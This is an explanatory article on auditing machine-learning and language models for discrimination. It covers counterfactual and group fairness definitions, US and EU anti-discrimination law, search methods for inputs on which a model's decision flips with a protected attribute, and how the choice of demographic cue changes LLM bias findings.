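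Suppose everyone has a hidden number *U*, spread evenly between 0 and 1, that stands for how easily they can stay in work. Women have a career gap if *U* is below 0.4 and men if *U* is below 0.1, which reproduces the 40 and 10 in the example. A woman with a gap would still have one as a man only if her *U* were below 0.1, and the chance of that is one in four. So 30 of the 40 rejected women would have been accepted as men, and the model is not counterfactually fair. The swap did not reveal this because it changed the label but left the gap in place.

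These figures depend on an untestable assumption. Suppose instead that two unrelated hidden numbers decide whether each person would have a gap, one if they were a woman and the other if they were a man. The data would be identical, with gaps for 40 women and 10 men. But if they had been men, 36 of the 40 rejected women would have been accepted and 6 of the 60 accepted women would have been rejected. We never observe the same person as both a woman and a man, so no data can distinguish the two versions. Kusner and colleagues concede that such assumptions are in general unfalsifiable, even with experimental data, and treat a causal model as a provisional conjecture.

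In the example, the model fails under both assumptions, but it could pass under a different causal graph. Suppose sex has no effect on careers, but the company advertised to women mainly through a scheme for people returning to work. Female applicants would still have more career gaps. Yet if any one of them had been a man, her career would have been the same, and so would the model's decision. The model would be counterfactually fair even though it accepted 60 per cent of women and 90 per cent of men.

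The verdict can also change if the gap is a legitimate criterion. In an appendix, Kusner and colleagues discuss the University of California, Berkeley, which in the 1970s admitted a smaller share of female applicants than male applicants. Women tended to apply for more competitive courses. Kusner and colleagues argue that if women chose those courses freely, the university need not correct for the choice, and only a direct effect of sex on admission would be unfair. They therefore define a *path-dependent* version of counterfactual fairness, which holds features on acceptable paths at their actual values and changes only the rest.

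If the career gap is acceptable in this sense, the calculation changes a woman's sex but keeps her gap, and the hiring model passes. Swapping the label does the same thing. An attribute swap therefore tests counterfactual fairness for someone who accepts every feature that the edit leaves unchanged.

### A model can fail the swap and still be counterfactually fair

Kusner and colleagues also describe a car insurer that wants to predict accidents. In their example, aggressive drivers have more accidents and prefer red cars. Members of one racial group also prefer red cars but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. Let *A* be 1 for that group and 0 for others, let *U* be aggressiveness, and let *X* = *A* + *U* be the preference for red cars. Accidents depend only on *U*.

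An insurer that sets prices by *X* alone passes the swap because it doesn't use race, but it overcharges the group that likes red cars. An insurer that sets prices by *X* − *A* recovers each driver's aggressiveness and is counterfactually fair, but it fails the swap. A driver in the red-car group, with *A* = 1 and *X* = 3, is charged 3 − 1 = 2. If the auditor changes the race label to *A* = 0 and leaves *X* at 3, the price rises to 3, because those values describe a more aggressive driver. If the same driver had belonged to the other group, *X* would have been 2 and the price would still have been 2.

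The problem of the graph also arises with real data. Kusner and colleagues predicted the first-year grades of law students from a survey of 21,790 people at 163 schools. A model that used every feature had an error of 0.873, and leaving out race and sex raised it to 0.894. Two models designed to be counterfactually fair were less accurate, with errors of 0.918 and 0.929. To check the first two models, the researchers generated imaginary students from their own causal graph. Predictions shifted when they changed a student's race but barely moved when they changed sex. They explain that their fitted graph has only a weak link from sex to grades and test scores, so the finding depends on that graph being right.

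### Group fairness and the dispute over demographic parity

Group criteria ignore hypothetical lives and compare actual rates. *Demographic parity*, also called statistical parity, requires the same acceptance rate in each group:

$$P(\hat Y=1\mid A=0)=P(\hat Y=1\mid A=1)$$

At 60 against 90 per cent, the hiring model fails, whether or not the gap is a legitimate criterion. *Equality of opportunity* makes the same comparison only among people who would in fact do well, written *Y* = 1:

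$$P(\hat Y=1\mid A=0,Y=1)=P(\hat Y=1\mid A=1,Y=1)$$

Whether the model meets this criterion depends on whether a gap predicts how well someone would do the job. Suppose half of the applicants with a gap would do the job well, and so would half of those without one. The model then accepts 30 of the 50 capable women and 45 of the 50 capable men, so it fails. If instead nobody with a gap would do the job well, the model accepts every capable applicant of either sex and passes. An attribute swap tests neither criterion, because it compares each application with an edited copy of itself rather than comparing the women with the men.

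Equal selection rates can hide unfairness too. Dwork and colleagues describe an employer who meets demographic parity by choosing unqualified members of a minority, to build a case against hiring from that minority in future.

Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argued that the two definitions are nearly equivalent. This would be convenient because demographic parity is easy to measure and counterfactual fairness is not. They reason that a counterfactually fair prediction depends only on background factors. If those factors are independent of the protected attribute, the predictions are too, so prediction rates are equal across groups and the model satisfies demographic parity. For the converse, they take any model that satisfies demographic parity and define its output to be the background factor *U*. Parity makes *U* independent of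 the protected attribute, so the model counts as counterfactually fair.

Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, rejects the second argument. Silva, who co-wrote the original definition with three others, objects that calling a number a background factor does not make it a cause of anything. As a counterexample, suppose a model scores each applicant by how many standard deviations they are above or below the average for their own sex, and that scores follow a bell curve. Both sexes then have the same distribution of scores, so parity holds. If a woman who scores 2 had been a man, her expected score would be 2*ρ*, where *ρ* is the correlation between the scores people would get as women and as men. She is sure to score 2 again only if *ρ* is 1. No experiment can measure *ρ*, for the same reason that no data could show how many of the 40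 rejected women would have been accepted.

Silva accepts the first argument only for a special case. The argument fails when the attribute and the background factors are related, as in the scheme for returning workers, and the path-dependent version of the definition has no simple link to parity either. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves that the basic definition implies parity in the Berkeley case if nothing confounds the data, and treats this as a drawback. Every department could admit women and men at the same rate, and the university would still admit a smaller share of women if more of them applied to the competitive departments.

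The two sides are closer on the mathematics than their titles suggest. Rosenblatt and Witter state that they build a causal model of their own choice, and they cite an earlier proof that parity does not guarantee counterfactual fairness when the causal model is given in advance. An auditor can't invent a causal model to suit the system under test, so Silva is right about audits. Comparing acceptance rates is still useful if sex is independent of the background factors and no causal path from sex to the decision is exempted as fair. Unequal rates then rule out counterfactual fairness without any estimate of who would have been accepted as a man, but equal rates would not establish it.

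### When the decision ought to change

All of this assumes that the protected attribute has no bearing on the correct answer, but in medicine it sometimes does. The World Health Organization's threshold for anaemia is 130 grams of haemoglobin per litre of blood for men and 120 for women who are not pregnant. At 125 grams, a man is anaemic and a woman is not. A diagnostic model that gives both the same answer is wrong about one of them, so the test should require the answer to change when the patient's sex is swapped. At 110 or 140 grams, the correct answer is the same for both sexes, so the test should require the model's answer to stay the same. An auditor therefore needs medical knowledge to set the requirement for each case.

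Group membership can also change what other evidence means. Dwork and colleagues imagine two cultures. In one, the most talented students go into science and the less talented into finance, and in the other it is the reverse. An employer who looks for talent among finance students will do well in the second culture but choose the wrong people in the first. A model that selects this way passes a swap of the culture label, even though it makes these mistakes because it ignores culture.

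Silva discusses a similar case involving disability. Two college applicants both score 150 on a test, but one has a disability that halves the time available for study. Suppose the disabled applicant would have scored 165 without the disability, and the other would have scored 135 with it. A counterfactually fair model might average each person's two scores, which gives 157.5 and 142.5. This ranks the disabled applicant higher, which many people would think fair, but the model fails an attribute swap because its output changes when the disability is changed and the score is kept at 150.

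Silva also raises a harder objection. Someone who faced obstacles before college will often face them there too, and may be more likely to fail despite equal talent. Silva answers that institutions should carry more of that risk, through public funds or easier transfers between courses. An auditor can't learn from a probe whether the decision should reflect a person's talent or their actual odds of success.

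### What the law measures

American employment law has a counterpart to the attribute swap. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate against anyone "because of" race, sex and certain other characteristics. The usual test for such language is but-for causation, which the Supreme Court explained in *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020) as changing one thing at a time and seeing whether the outcome changes. This test is central to a claim of *disparate treatment*, or intentional discrimination, although a plaintiff can also win by showing that sex was one motivating factor among several. Whether editing a name or label changes only one thing is a separate question.

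A model that passes the swap test can still be part of disparate treatment. If managers adopted the career-gap rule to keep women out, the rule is intentional discrimination, even though swapping an applicant's sex changes no decision. A correction that makes a model fairer under another definition may also be illegal. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 bars employers from adjusting employment test scores by race or sex, which includes scoring applicants against the average for their own sex.

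Group fairness corresponds to *disparate impact*. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled against a company that required a high-school diploma or a passing score on an intelligence test. The requirements excluded more Black applicants and were not significantly related to job performance. In such a case now, the plaintiff first shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. The employer can then defend the practice by showing that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Even then, the plaintiff can win by showing that the employer refuses an equally effective alternative with less impact.

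For the first step, federal agencies have long used the *four-fifths rule* from their 1978 Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Under this rule, a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. The career-gap model's ratio is 60/90, or 0.67, so it fails. The softer rule that accepted 88 per cent of women and 97 per cent of men has a ratio of 0.91 and would pass. The employer may still justify the gap rule at the second step, so failing the first does not make the model illegal.

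The federal government now wants to make that step much easier for employers. *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII*, a Justice Department opinion issued by the Office of Legal Counsel on June 9, 2026, declared the Uniform Guidelines unconstitutional. It argued that liability for unequal effects alone pushes employers to base decisions on race. On its reading, employment practices are presumed to be job-related, and an employer only has to show that a practice is "rational, convenient, or helpful" for a valid business purpose. The career-gap rule would probably pass that test.

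The opinion did not change the statute. It binds only the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, according to *The Death of Disparate Impact*, an analysis by the law firm Epstein Becker Green. The EEOC had already dropped its pending disparate-impact cases in 2025, but workers can still sue in federal court, and New York, New Jersey, California and other states allow such claims under their own laws. The EEOC has also sent the White House a proposal to rescind decades-old hiring guidelines, presumably the Uniform Guidelines (Law360, *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*). The Education Department rescinded its disparate-impact rule in July (ABC News, *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, 2026), and the Federal Trade Commission has given up disparate-impact cases (Law360, *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*).

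New York City still requires employers to measure group outcomes. Under its Local Law 144, an employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates must have an independent auditor examine the tool every year and publish a summary of the results. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate, for groups defined by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. For the career-gap model, this ratio would be 0.67 for women and 1.00 for men. The law doesn't require an attribute swap. It also sets no minimum ratio, so the employer could publish the 0.67 and keep using the model, subject to other discrimination laws.

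The European Union's AI Act classes most systems for hiring and for assessing people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Their providers must examine training and test data for biases likely to lead to illegal discrimination, and document the metrics they used to measure potentially discriminatory impacts. The Act does not specify a metric, so a provider could report an attribute swap, a comparison of group rates or both. It originally scheduled these duties for August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest.

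## How are the inputs on which a model discriminates found?

An auditor running an attribute swap has to choose which applications to test, and on most of them the swap reveals nothing. Suppose a bank's model gives applicants a whole-number score from 0 to 100, approves everyone who scores at least 50, and gives men 4 points more than otherwise identical women. Among women, the swap changes the decision only for those who score from 46 to 49. A woman who scores 80 would be approved either way, and a woman who scores 20 would be rejected either way.

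The search must find such borderline applicants, whose decision flips when only the protected attribute changes. Checking one application takes little computation, because the protected attribute has only a few possible values. But a form with ten other questions and ten possible answers to each allows ten billion combinations. Exhaustive verifiers such as PyFair try to cover all the combinations, whereas the methods below explore only some of them and can't show that no failing input exists.

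Software engineers developed most of these methods between 2017 and 2024. The counts of failing inputs they reported are now dated, and come from small models and a few public datasets, such as American census records labelled with whether the person earns more than $50,000. The engineers wanted many failing inputs because they also used them to retrain the models.

### Random sampling, local search and decision paths

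The simplest method is Themis, which Galhotra, Brun and Meliou published in 2017. It creates an applicant by picking a random value for every attribute, swaps the protected attribute to see whether the decision changes, and repeats. Themis works on any model, but most of its tests are on applicants who are nowhere near the borderline.

Aequitas, by Udeshi and colleagues, also starts at random, but it then searches around each failure. It makes small changes to the non-protected attributes of the failing input and runs the swap again, because someone who closely resembles a borderline applicant is probably borderline too. When changing an attribute produces another failure, Aequitas becomes more likely to choose that attribute again. It uses one set of probabilities for all applicants, although the attribute worth changing may differ between applicants. As a result, it often generates the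 same inputs again.

In *Automated Test Generation to Detect Individual Discrimination in AI Models*, Agarwal, Lohia and colleagues (2019) tried to reach more varied applicants with symbolic execution, a technique for testing ordinary programs. Suppose a program checks whether *x* + *y* is positive and then whether *x* − *y* is positive. The input *x* = 2, *y* = 3 passes the first check and fails the second. To explore a new path, the tester keeps the first result, reverses the second, and uses a constraint solver to find numbers that fit, such as *x* = 3, *y* = 2.

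Many machine-learning models have no readable conditions of this kind, so the researchers approximated them using LIME, a tool that feeds a model many variations of one input and fits a simple explanation to the outputs. They built a small decision tree from these explanations. One applicant's path through the tree might be "income above $60,000, debt below $20,000, more than two years in the job". Reversing the debt condition produces an applicant with debt of $20,000 or more, whom the model may treat differently.

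Until the search finds a failure, it reverses conditions in which the tree has high confidence, to reach different kinds of applicant. After a failure, it reverses low-confidence conditions, which probably matter little to the decision, and so collects similar failures. On eight datasets, this method produced 3.72 times more successful test cases than Themis. However, the tree only approximates the model, and building trees and solving constraints takes time.

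### Following the gradient

A neural network offers a more direct guide. Its *gradient* shows, for each attribute, how fast the output changes as that attribute changes. Szegedy and colleagues' successors used gradients to find adversarial pictures. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Fairness Testing of Neural Classifiers through Adversarial Sampling*, used them to find discrimination. Their algorithm, the Adversarial Discrimination Finder (ADF), works as follows:

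1. Take a record *x* from the training data.
2. Try every other value of the protected attribute. If one of them changes the decision, save *x* and go to step 6.
3. Otherwise, keep the variant *x′* whose output differs most from the output for *x*.
4. Compute the gradient of the loss for both records. The loss measures how far the output is from the correct answer.
5. Where the two gradients have the same sign, move that attribute by one unit in the direction that raises the loss, in both records. Leave the protected attribute and all the others alone. If a value leaves its permitted range, reset it to the nearest permitted value. Return to step 2, up to ten times.
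6. Around each saved record, pick a non-protected attribute at random, favouring those with small gradients. Move it one unit up or down and repeat the swap. Do this up to 1,000 times.

Step 5 pushes both records towards the borderline. They start at different distances from it, so one may cross before the other.

As an example of one round, suppose a lending model gives 8 points for each $10,000 of income, subtracts 6 for each $10,000 of debt, and adds 5 for each year in the current job. It also adds 2 points per child for a man and subtracts 2 per child for a woman. The pass mark is 50. A woman with an income of $80,000, debts of $50,000, seven years in her job and one child scores 64 − 30 + 35 − 2 = 67. A man with the same details would score 71, so changing the applicant's sex doesn't change the decision.

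The correct answer for her is "approve", so raising the loss means lowering the score. Less income, more debt and fewer years in the job lower the score for both sexes. Having fewer children lowers a man's score but raises a woman's, so ADF does not change the number of children. After one step, the applicant has an income of $70,000, debts of $60,000 and six years in her job. She now scores 48 and is denied the loan, while the same applicant as a man scores 52 and gets it.

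ADF then searches around this pair. The number of children has the smallest gradient, so ADF changes that number about half the time. With a second child, the scores are 46 and 54, which is another failure. With no children, both scores are 50 and the model approves both, so this pair is not a failure.

Zhang and colleagues compared ADF with Aequitas on census, credit and bank-marketing data, allowing each method about a million inputs. ADF found nearly 25 times more distinct failing inputs on average. On the census data, with sex as the protected attribute, ADF found 47,644 and Aequitas found 2,930. They also gave ADF and the symbolic method 500 seconds each, and ADF found 4,164 failing inputs while the symbolic method found 280. Across all the timed tests, the two methods succeeded on almost the same share of the inputs they tried (42.8 and 41.5 per cent), so ADF found more than the symbolic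 method almost entirely because it tried inputs faster.

Computing a gradient requires access to the model's internals, which an outside auditor rarely has. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *MAFT*, estimated it from the outputs alone. They increased one attribute *i* by a small amount *h* and measured how much the output changed:

$$\tilde g_i=\frac{f(x+h\,e_i)-f(x)}{h}$$

Here *e<sub>i</sub>* is a vector with a 1 in position *i* and zeros elsewhere. For *f*(*x*) = *x*² at *x* = 2, with *h* = 0.001, the formula gives 4.001, and the true gradient is 4. On coded tables the researchers recommend *h* = 1, the smallest amount by which an attribute can change. The estimate doesn't need to be precise, because ADF's step 5 uses only the sign of each gradient.

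MAFT found 7.9 per cent more failing inputs than ADF, a difference that is not statistically significant, and worked 71 per cent faster. Its speed comes from EIDIG, a later version of ADF on which MAFT builds and which was faster still when using true gradients. An outside auditor therefore loses little by not seeing inside the model, as long as the model returns a probability. If the model returns only "approve" or "deny", most small changes to an input leave the answer unchanged, and the estimated gradient is zero. MAFT also needs one extra query per attribute for each gradient, which adds up if the auditor pays per query.

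### Attacks under a fair measure of similarity

All these methods change the column for race or sex, so they reveal nothing if the developer has deleted that column. A second family of methods can still test such a model by looking for similar people whom it treats differently. These methods start from a measure of similarity, as in Dwork and colleagues' definition of individual fairness.

In *Statistical Inference for Individual Fairness*, Maity, Xue and colleagues (2021) used census data to learn a measure of the distance between two people's records. They trained two simple models to predict sex and race from the other attributes, and identified the directions in the data that those models relied on. Moving a record along these directions adds no distance, because it only makes the record look more typical of another sex or race, while any other move counts in full.

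The attack starts from a real record *x*<sub>0</sub> with correct answer *y*<sub>0</sub> and follows the gradient of

$$\ell(f(x),y_0)-\lambda\, d^2(x,x_0)$$

where ℓ is the loss, *d* the measure of similarity and λ the penalty for moving away. The attack raises the loss as far as it can while staying close to *x*<sub>0</sub>, so it moves mainly along the free directions. Write *x*<sub>T</sub> for the record it reaches after a fixed number of steps, *T*. The null hypothesis is that the attack multiplies the loss by no more than δ on average:

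$$H_0:\ \text{average of }\ \frac{\ell(f(x_T),\,y_0)}{\ell(f(x_0),\,y_0)}\ \text{ is at most }\ \delta$$

Maity and colleagues set δ at 1.25, by analogy with the four-fifths rule. The analogy is loose because the rule compares groups' selection rates, not losses.

The auditor computes the ratio for *n* records that the developer did not use for training, then takes the mean *S* and the standard deviation *V*. At the 5 per cent level, the test rejects the model if

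$$S-1.645\,\frac{V}{\sqrt n}>\delta$$

For example, if the mean is 1.5 and the standard deviation is 2, the result with 400 records is 1.34 and the model fails. With 100 records the result is 1.17, and the test can't reject the model. In large samples, the test has at most a 5 per cent chance of rejecting a model that satisfies the null hypothesis. It doesn't guarantee a similar limit on the chance of missing an unfair model, because the attack may stop before it finds the worst similar record.

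In the census study, none of the models received race or sex as an input. An ordinary network still failed all ten repetitions of the test, with an average statistic of 3.68. A model trained for group fairness did worse, at 5.71, although it had almost eliminated the difference in error rates between men and women. A model trained for individual fairness passed all ten times, with an average of 1.02, but its accuracy, averaged over the two classes, was 76.5 per cent, compared with 81.7 per cent for the ordinary network.

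The test's results depend on the measure of similarity. When the researchers rotated the free direction by 5 or 10 degrees in a simulation, the test began to reject models for relying heavily on a legitimate feature.

Castiglione, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *fAux*, avoid both the measure and the edited records. They train an auxiliary model to predict the protected attribute from the other features, then compare its gradient with that of the model under test. In the version that did best overall, each gradient is scaled to length 1, and a record passes if

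$$\left|\frac{\nabla f_{\text{test}}}{\|\nabla f_{\text{test}}\|}\cdot\frac{\nabla f_{\text{aux}}}{\|\nabla f_{\text{aux}}\|}\right|\le\delta$$

The left side is 1 if the changes that make someone look more like a woman are also the changes that most affect the decision, and 0 if those changes don't affect the decision. Suppose only the length of a career gap predicts sex, so the auxiliary gradient over income and gap is (0, 1). A hiring model with gradient (0.6, −0.8) scores 0.8, and one that uses only income scores 0.

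On eight synthetic datasets with known bias, this version had an average precision between 0.82 and 1.00, where 1 means it ranked every unfair case above every fair one. Maity and colleagues' attack scored between 0.40 and 0.82. fAux was little better than guessing when the bias in the data was weak, and it did worse when the auxiliary model was inaccurate. Scaling the gradients also discards their size, so a model that barely responds to a career gap can score as badly as one that rejects people for it.

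Both methods can detect a model that penalises career gaps, but they treat every feature that predicts sex as suspect, whether or not it is a legitimate criterion.

### Searching in text

The text version of ADF can't move a column up or down by one unit, so it replaces a word with one of the ten most similar words in a list. In the paper's example, a model rates Wikipedia comments for toxicity, and ADF compares two versions of a comment, one with "African" and the other with "Latino". To find a failure, ADF also replaces "Jews" in both versions with one of its ten listed "synonyms", which include "Christians", "Nazis" and "Germans". The two versions still differ only in the swapped word, but this edit changes the comment's meaning.

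Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Double Perturbation*, use a language model to suggest the replacements. It hides one word at a time and proposes likely words for the gap. After changing up to three words this way, the researchers swap a protected pair such as "actor" and "actress", written *p*, and average the change in the model's output over all the new sentences:

$$B_p=\mathbb{E}_x\big[f(x\oplus p)-f(x)\big]$$

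where *x* ⊕ *p* is the sentence after the swap. They tested a model that classifies film reviews, starting with 34 sentences on which the swaps made almost no difference. From these they built 2.3 million sentences, and most of the word pairs now showed a noticeable bias. For "actor" and "actress", the original data contained just two sentences, with a slight bias against "actress". Across 141,780 variants of those two, the bias favoured "actress". Two sentences were clearly too few, but 141,780 variants of two sentences are not 141,780 independent observations either.

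The same researchers also looked for single failures near the test sentences, this time swapping synonyms such as "film" and "movie". For a network trained to resist such swaps, they found a nearby sentence that failed for 96 per cent of the test examples. People judged that the swap preserved the sentiment in only 71 per cent of a sample of the failing sentences, compared with 85 per cent of the originals. The network may therefore have been right to change its answer in some of the apparent failures.

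A swap can also miss a mistake that the model makes for everyone, such as wrongly denying a loan to both the man and the woman. *Perturbation Effects on Accuracy and Fairness among Similar Individuals* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2024) introduced RIFair, a method that also compares the model's answers with the correct one. It makes the same edits to both versions and looks for three outcomes: only the original gets the right answer, only the swapped version does, or both get the same wrong one. Averaged over seven kinds of model, it could produce at least one of these outcomes for 73 per cent of records. The figure ranged from 23 per cent for BERT, which read the records as text, to 99 per cent for a model designed for tables.

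Chatbots are harder to test because their answers may be whole paragraphs that vary in wording. *Toward Systematic Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Parziale, Catolino and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework called CAFFE, in which the tester first records the purpose of the prompt, any earlier conversation, the model's version and settings, and how similar two answers must be to pass. CAFFE then generates pairs of prompts based on known stereotypes and measures how close the answers are in meaning. On models from the GPT, Llama and Mistral families, it detected up to 60 per cent more fairness violations than METAL, an earlier framework.

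A score for similarity in meaning is an imprecise way to compare decisions, since two long letters may score as similar even if one says "approve" and the other "decline". CAFFE also doesn't use a gradient to search for borderline inputs. It uses stereotypes to choose where to look for failures, so it is unlikely to find a bias that nobody suspected.

### People who could not exist

Many of the inputs that these searches find don't describe real people. ADF's paper shows one round of changes to a real census record. Weekly working hours rise from 40 to 41, and the code for the person's native country falls from 100, which stands for "missing", to 99. No country has that code, so ADF resets it to 39, the last one on the list. Country codes have no meaningful order, and resetting each value to its own permitted range doesn't prevent absurd combinations, such as a loan to a 10-year-old, an example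 from *Latent Imitator* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2023). In one of RIFair's examples, the edits turn "Grade 10" into "Grade degree" and replace the person's age with a placeholder for an unknown word. The model's decision then depends on whether the person is described as Black or as being of two or more races.

A flip on such an input shows that the protected attribute can affect the model's output, but not that the model would treat any real applicant differently. A neural network's behaviour far from its training data may be close to arbitrary, and perhaps no one will ever submit an application like that.

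Xiao and colleagues designed Latent Imitator to find more realistic failures. It uses a generator, a network trained to turn random lists of numbers into records that resemble the real data. The method generates a million records and runs the model under test on each one. It then fits a flat boundary between the random lists that led to approvals and those that led to denials. It moves each list straight onto this boundary, turns it back into a record and runs the swap on that record. Because the flat boundary is approximate, it also tests a point on either side.

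The researchers scored naturalness by comparing the failing inputs with the real data, on single attributes and on pairs. They also retrained the model on a sample of each method's failing inputs and measured how many real records still flipped. Before retraining, 16.3 per cent did. The table gives the results for race in the census data.

| Method | Failing inputs found in one hour | Naturalness score | Real records that flip after retraining |
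|---|---|---|---|
| Aequitas | 3,393 | 48% | not reported |
| Symbolic method | 2,893 | 46% | 14.1% |
| ADF | 11,827 | 67% | 13.6% |
| Latent Imitator | 132,018 | 82% | 8.6% |

The last column is the best evidence that naturalness matters. Each method supplied the same number of inputs for retraining, and those from Latent Imitator removed far more of the discrimination against real people. The naturalness score is weaker evidence because it describes a whole set of records, which can match the real data well on average and still include some records of people who could not exist.

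Restricting the search to realistic inputs can also exclude too much. A generator trained on past applicants rarely produces unusual ones, such as a 70-year-old student, so the search may miss discrimination against them.

### Why a count of failures is not a rate

The four methods in the table tested the same network, but their counts range from 2,893 to 132,018. The count depends on the method and on how long it runs. In Zhang, Wang and colleagues' experiments, ADF found 4,290 failures for race in the census data within 500 seconds. It found 139,179 when they limited the number of inputs instead of the time, although the network was no more discriminatory.

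A search also looks for new failures near those it has already found. When the same researchers swapped ethnic terms in 1,000 Wikipedia comments, one of their networks changed its answer on 117. Editing the other comments produced 166 more failures. ADF then searched near all these failures and collected 261,746 failing texts, 94.9 per cent of those it tried at that stage. The last two figures don't estimate how often the network discriminates. The closest estimate is the 117 in 1,000, which applies only to comments that mention an ethnic group.

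Random sampling can make a network look fairer than it is if the auditor draws from the wrong population. Xiao and colleagues ran the race swap on both randomly generated and real census records. The swap changed the network's decision for 7.1 per cent of the random records and 16.3 per cent of the real ones. For age, the figures were 10.7 and 26.9 per cent.

To estimate the share of people whose decision would change, the auditor has to run the swap on a random sample of the people the model will be used on. Maity and colleagues' test uses such a sample, so its result describes a population. But it measures the average increase in the model's loss after an attack on each person's record, rather than the share of decisions that would change.

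## Does the edit change only the protected attribute?

If a lending decision flips when "Greg Baker" becomes "Jamal Jones", an auditor can conclude that race made the difference only if the two applications differ only in race. Builders of test sets often take this for granted. *SCOPE* (Parziale, Voria et al., 2026) presents 120,640 pairs of prompts, "each pair differing only in the referenced social group". One pair consists of a question about how ease of employment affects men and the same question about women. Only one word changes, but men and women face different labour markets, so a good answer to one question may be a poor answer to the other.

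### What else a cue carries

Names vary with parents' income and education, so a name chosen to signal race may also signal class. Names also differ in how common they are and in whether they sound foreign. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) used three published lists of names, each name strongly associated with one race. On one list, the White men's names include Bill, Greg and Tom, and the Black men's names include Darnell and Tyrone. On another, the White men's names include Avrohom, Kacper and Vasilios, and the Black men's names include Ibrahima and Mamadou. An auditor who replaces Greg with Mamadou changes the applicant's apparent race, but also how familiar the name is and where the family seems to come from.

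Other cues have the same problem. Dialect alters vocabulary, grammar and register (how formal the text sounds), and a college can indicate class as well as race. An explicit label such as "the applicant is Black" seems to isolate race better, but people rarely write that in an application. A model trained to avoid open prejudice might treat the label as a sign of a bias test and answer more carefully. Outputs alone can't confirm this, though models do respond differently to labels than to other cues. Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, found that stating a Black identity made two open models refuse more requests, while writing in dialect made them refuse almost none. Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, asked models to write as a member of some group and found that a name such as "Ms. Garcia" produced less stereotyped text than "a Hispanic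 woman".

### One group, four cues

Tonneau and colleagues measured how much the choice of cue matters. They put 14.8 million prompts to Llama-3.1 8B, OLMo-2 7B and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 (December 2025). In each prompt, a user asked whether to see a doctor about a symptom, what starting salary to ask for, or whether some treatment they had experienced was illegal. The researchers chose questions to which the user's race and sex should make no difference, and required a yes, a no or a number. They signalled the user's identity in four ways:

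- a first name, in a note of what the model remembers about the user
- dialect, by translating the question into African American English (for race only)
- an earlier chatbot conversation by a real person from the group
- an explicit label, such as "a Black male", in the same kind of note

For each question *i*, they calculated how far a cue *c* for group *g* moved the model's average answer from its answer without any cue:

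$$\delta_i(c,g)=\bar y_i(c,g)-\bar y_i(\text{no cue})$$

If the model suggests a salary of $90,000 without a cue and $92,000 with one, the shift is $2,000. The researchers correlated these shifts across questions. The correlation was about 0.98 between Black and White users with the same kind of cue, but about 0.66 between users of the same race with different kinds of cue. Dialect had the lowest correlation with the other cues, at about 0.49.

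The pattern of answers therefore depended more on the kind of cue than on the race it signalled. But the models could still have treated the two groups unequally despite the 0.98 correlation. The shifts would correlate perfectly even if every Black user were told to ask for $5,000 less than a White user with the same question. The shared format probably also explains part of the figure, since adding a note about the user may change the answers whatever name it contains. The three lists of names hardly overlap, yet their shifts correlated at about 0.99. Dialect could lower only the 0.66 figure, because standard English was both its White version and the baseline.

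An audit for bias usually compares the average outcomes of two groups, and the choice of cue could reverse the result. Tonneau and colleagues calculated the ratio of Black to White outcomes for each cue, in nine combinations of task and model. In eight of the nine, at least two cues gave gaps in opposite directions, with confidence intervals that did not overlap. The same was true of eight of the nine combinations for gender. An auditor using a single cue would have contradicted the majority of cues 32.4 per cent of the time for race and 22.6 per cent for gender. The majority is not necessarily right, however, and the three lists of names, which behave almost identically, strongly influence it. Many of the gaps are also modest. OLMo-2's dialect gaps, the largest of the three models, were between 4 and 8 per cent.

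To find out why the cues disagreed, the researchers asked the models to guess each user's race. GPT-5.2 answered "Black" for 99 per cent of the prompts with a Black label, but for only 9 to 36 per cent of those with a Black name, depending on the list of names, and 10 per cent of those in dialect. OLMo-2 never guessed "Black" from dialect, although dialect changed its answers more than it changed the other models' answers. OLMo-2 may have responded to the wording without inferring race. A model's guess when asked is weak evidence of what it uses to answer other prompts, and some researchers edit its internal representations instead. The cues also changed how hard the prompts were to read, and reading difficulty predicted the answers in all nine combinations.

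In these results, the measured effect of race depended on which cue signalled it. When GPT-5.2 gave legal advice on identical questions, some cues led to more favourable answers for Black users and others to less favourable ones. Averaging the cues would not recover the true effect, because the average depends on which cues the auditor includes and how much weight each gets. Tonneau and colleagues recommend reporting every cue separately, along with the range. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar conclusion with six cues and seven models. Its cues were highly correlated overall, but the choice of cue could still change the findings on bias. An auditor who finds that a model gave worse advice to users with Black-sounding names therefore needs more evidence to say that it gave worse advice to Black users in general.

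### Dialect

The best-known early evidence that two cues for the same group can give opposite results comes from a study of dialect. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024), Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues adapted the matched guise, a sociolinguistic method in which listeners hear recordings in two dialects and judge the speakers. The researchers gave language models texts in African American English ("I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream") and standard English ("I am so happy..."), then compared how likely the models were to describe the speaker with various adjectives.

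The preprint *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024) tested twelve models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. When the prompt mentioned African Americans, the adjectives GPT-4 associated with them most strongly included "passionate", "intelligent" and "ambitious". When the only cue was dialect, they included "suspicious", "aggressive" and "ignorant". The models also judged imaginary trials in which the only evidence was a text by the defendant. They convicted 68.7 per cent of the defendants who used African American English and 62.1 per cent of those who used standard English. For defendants already found guilty of murder, they chose the death penalty in 27.7 per cent of cases when the text was in African American English and 22.8 per cent when it was in standard English.

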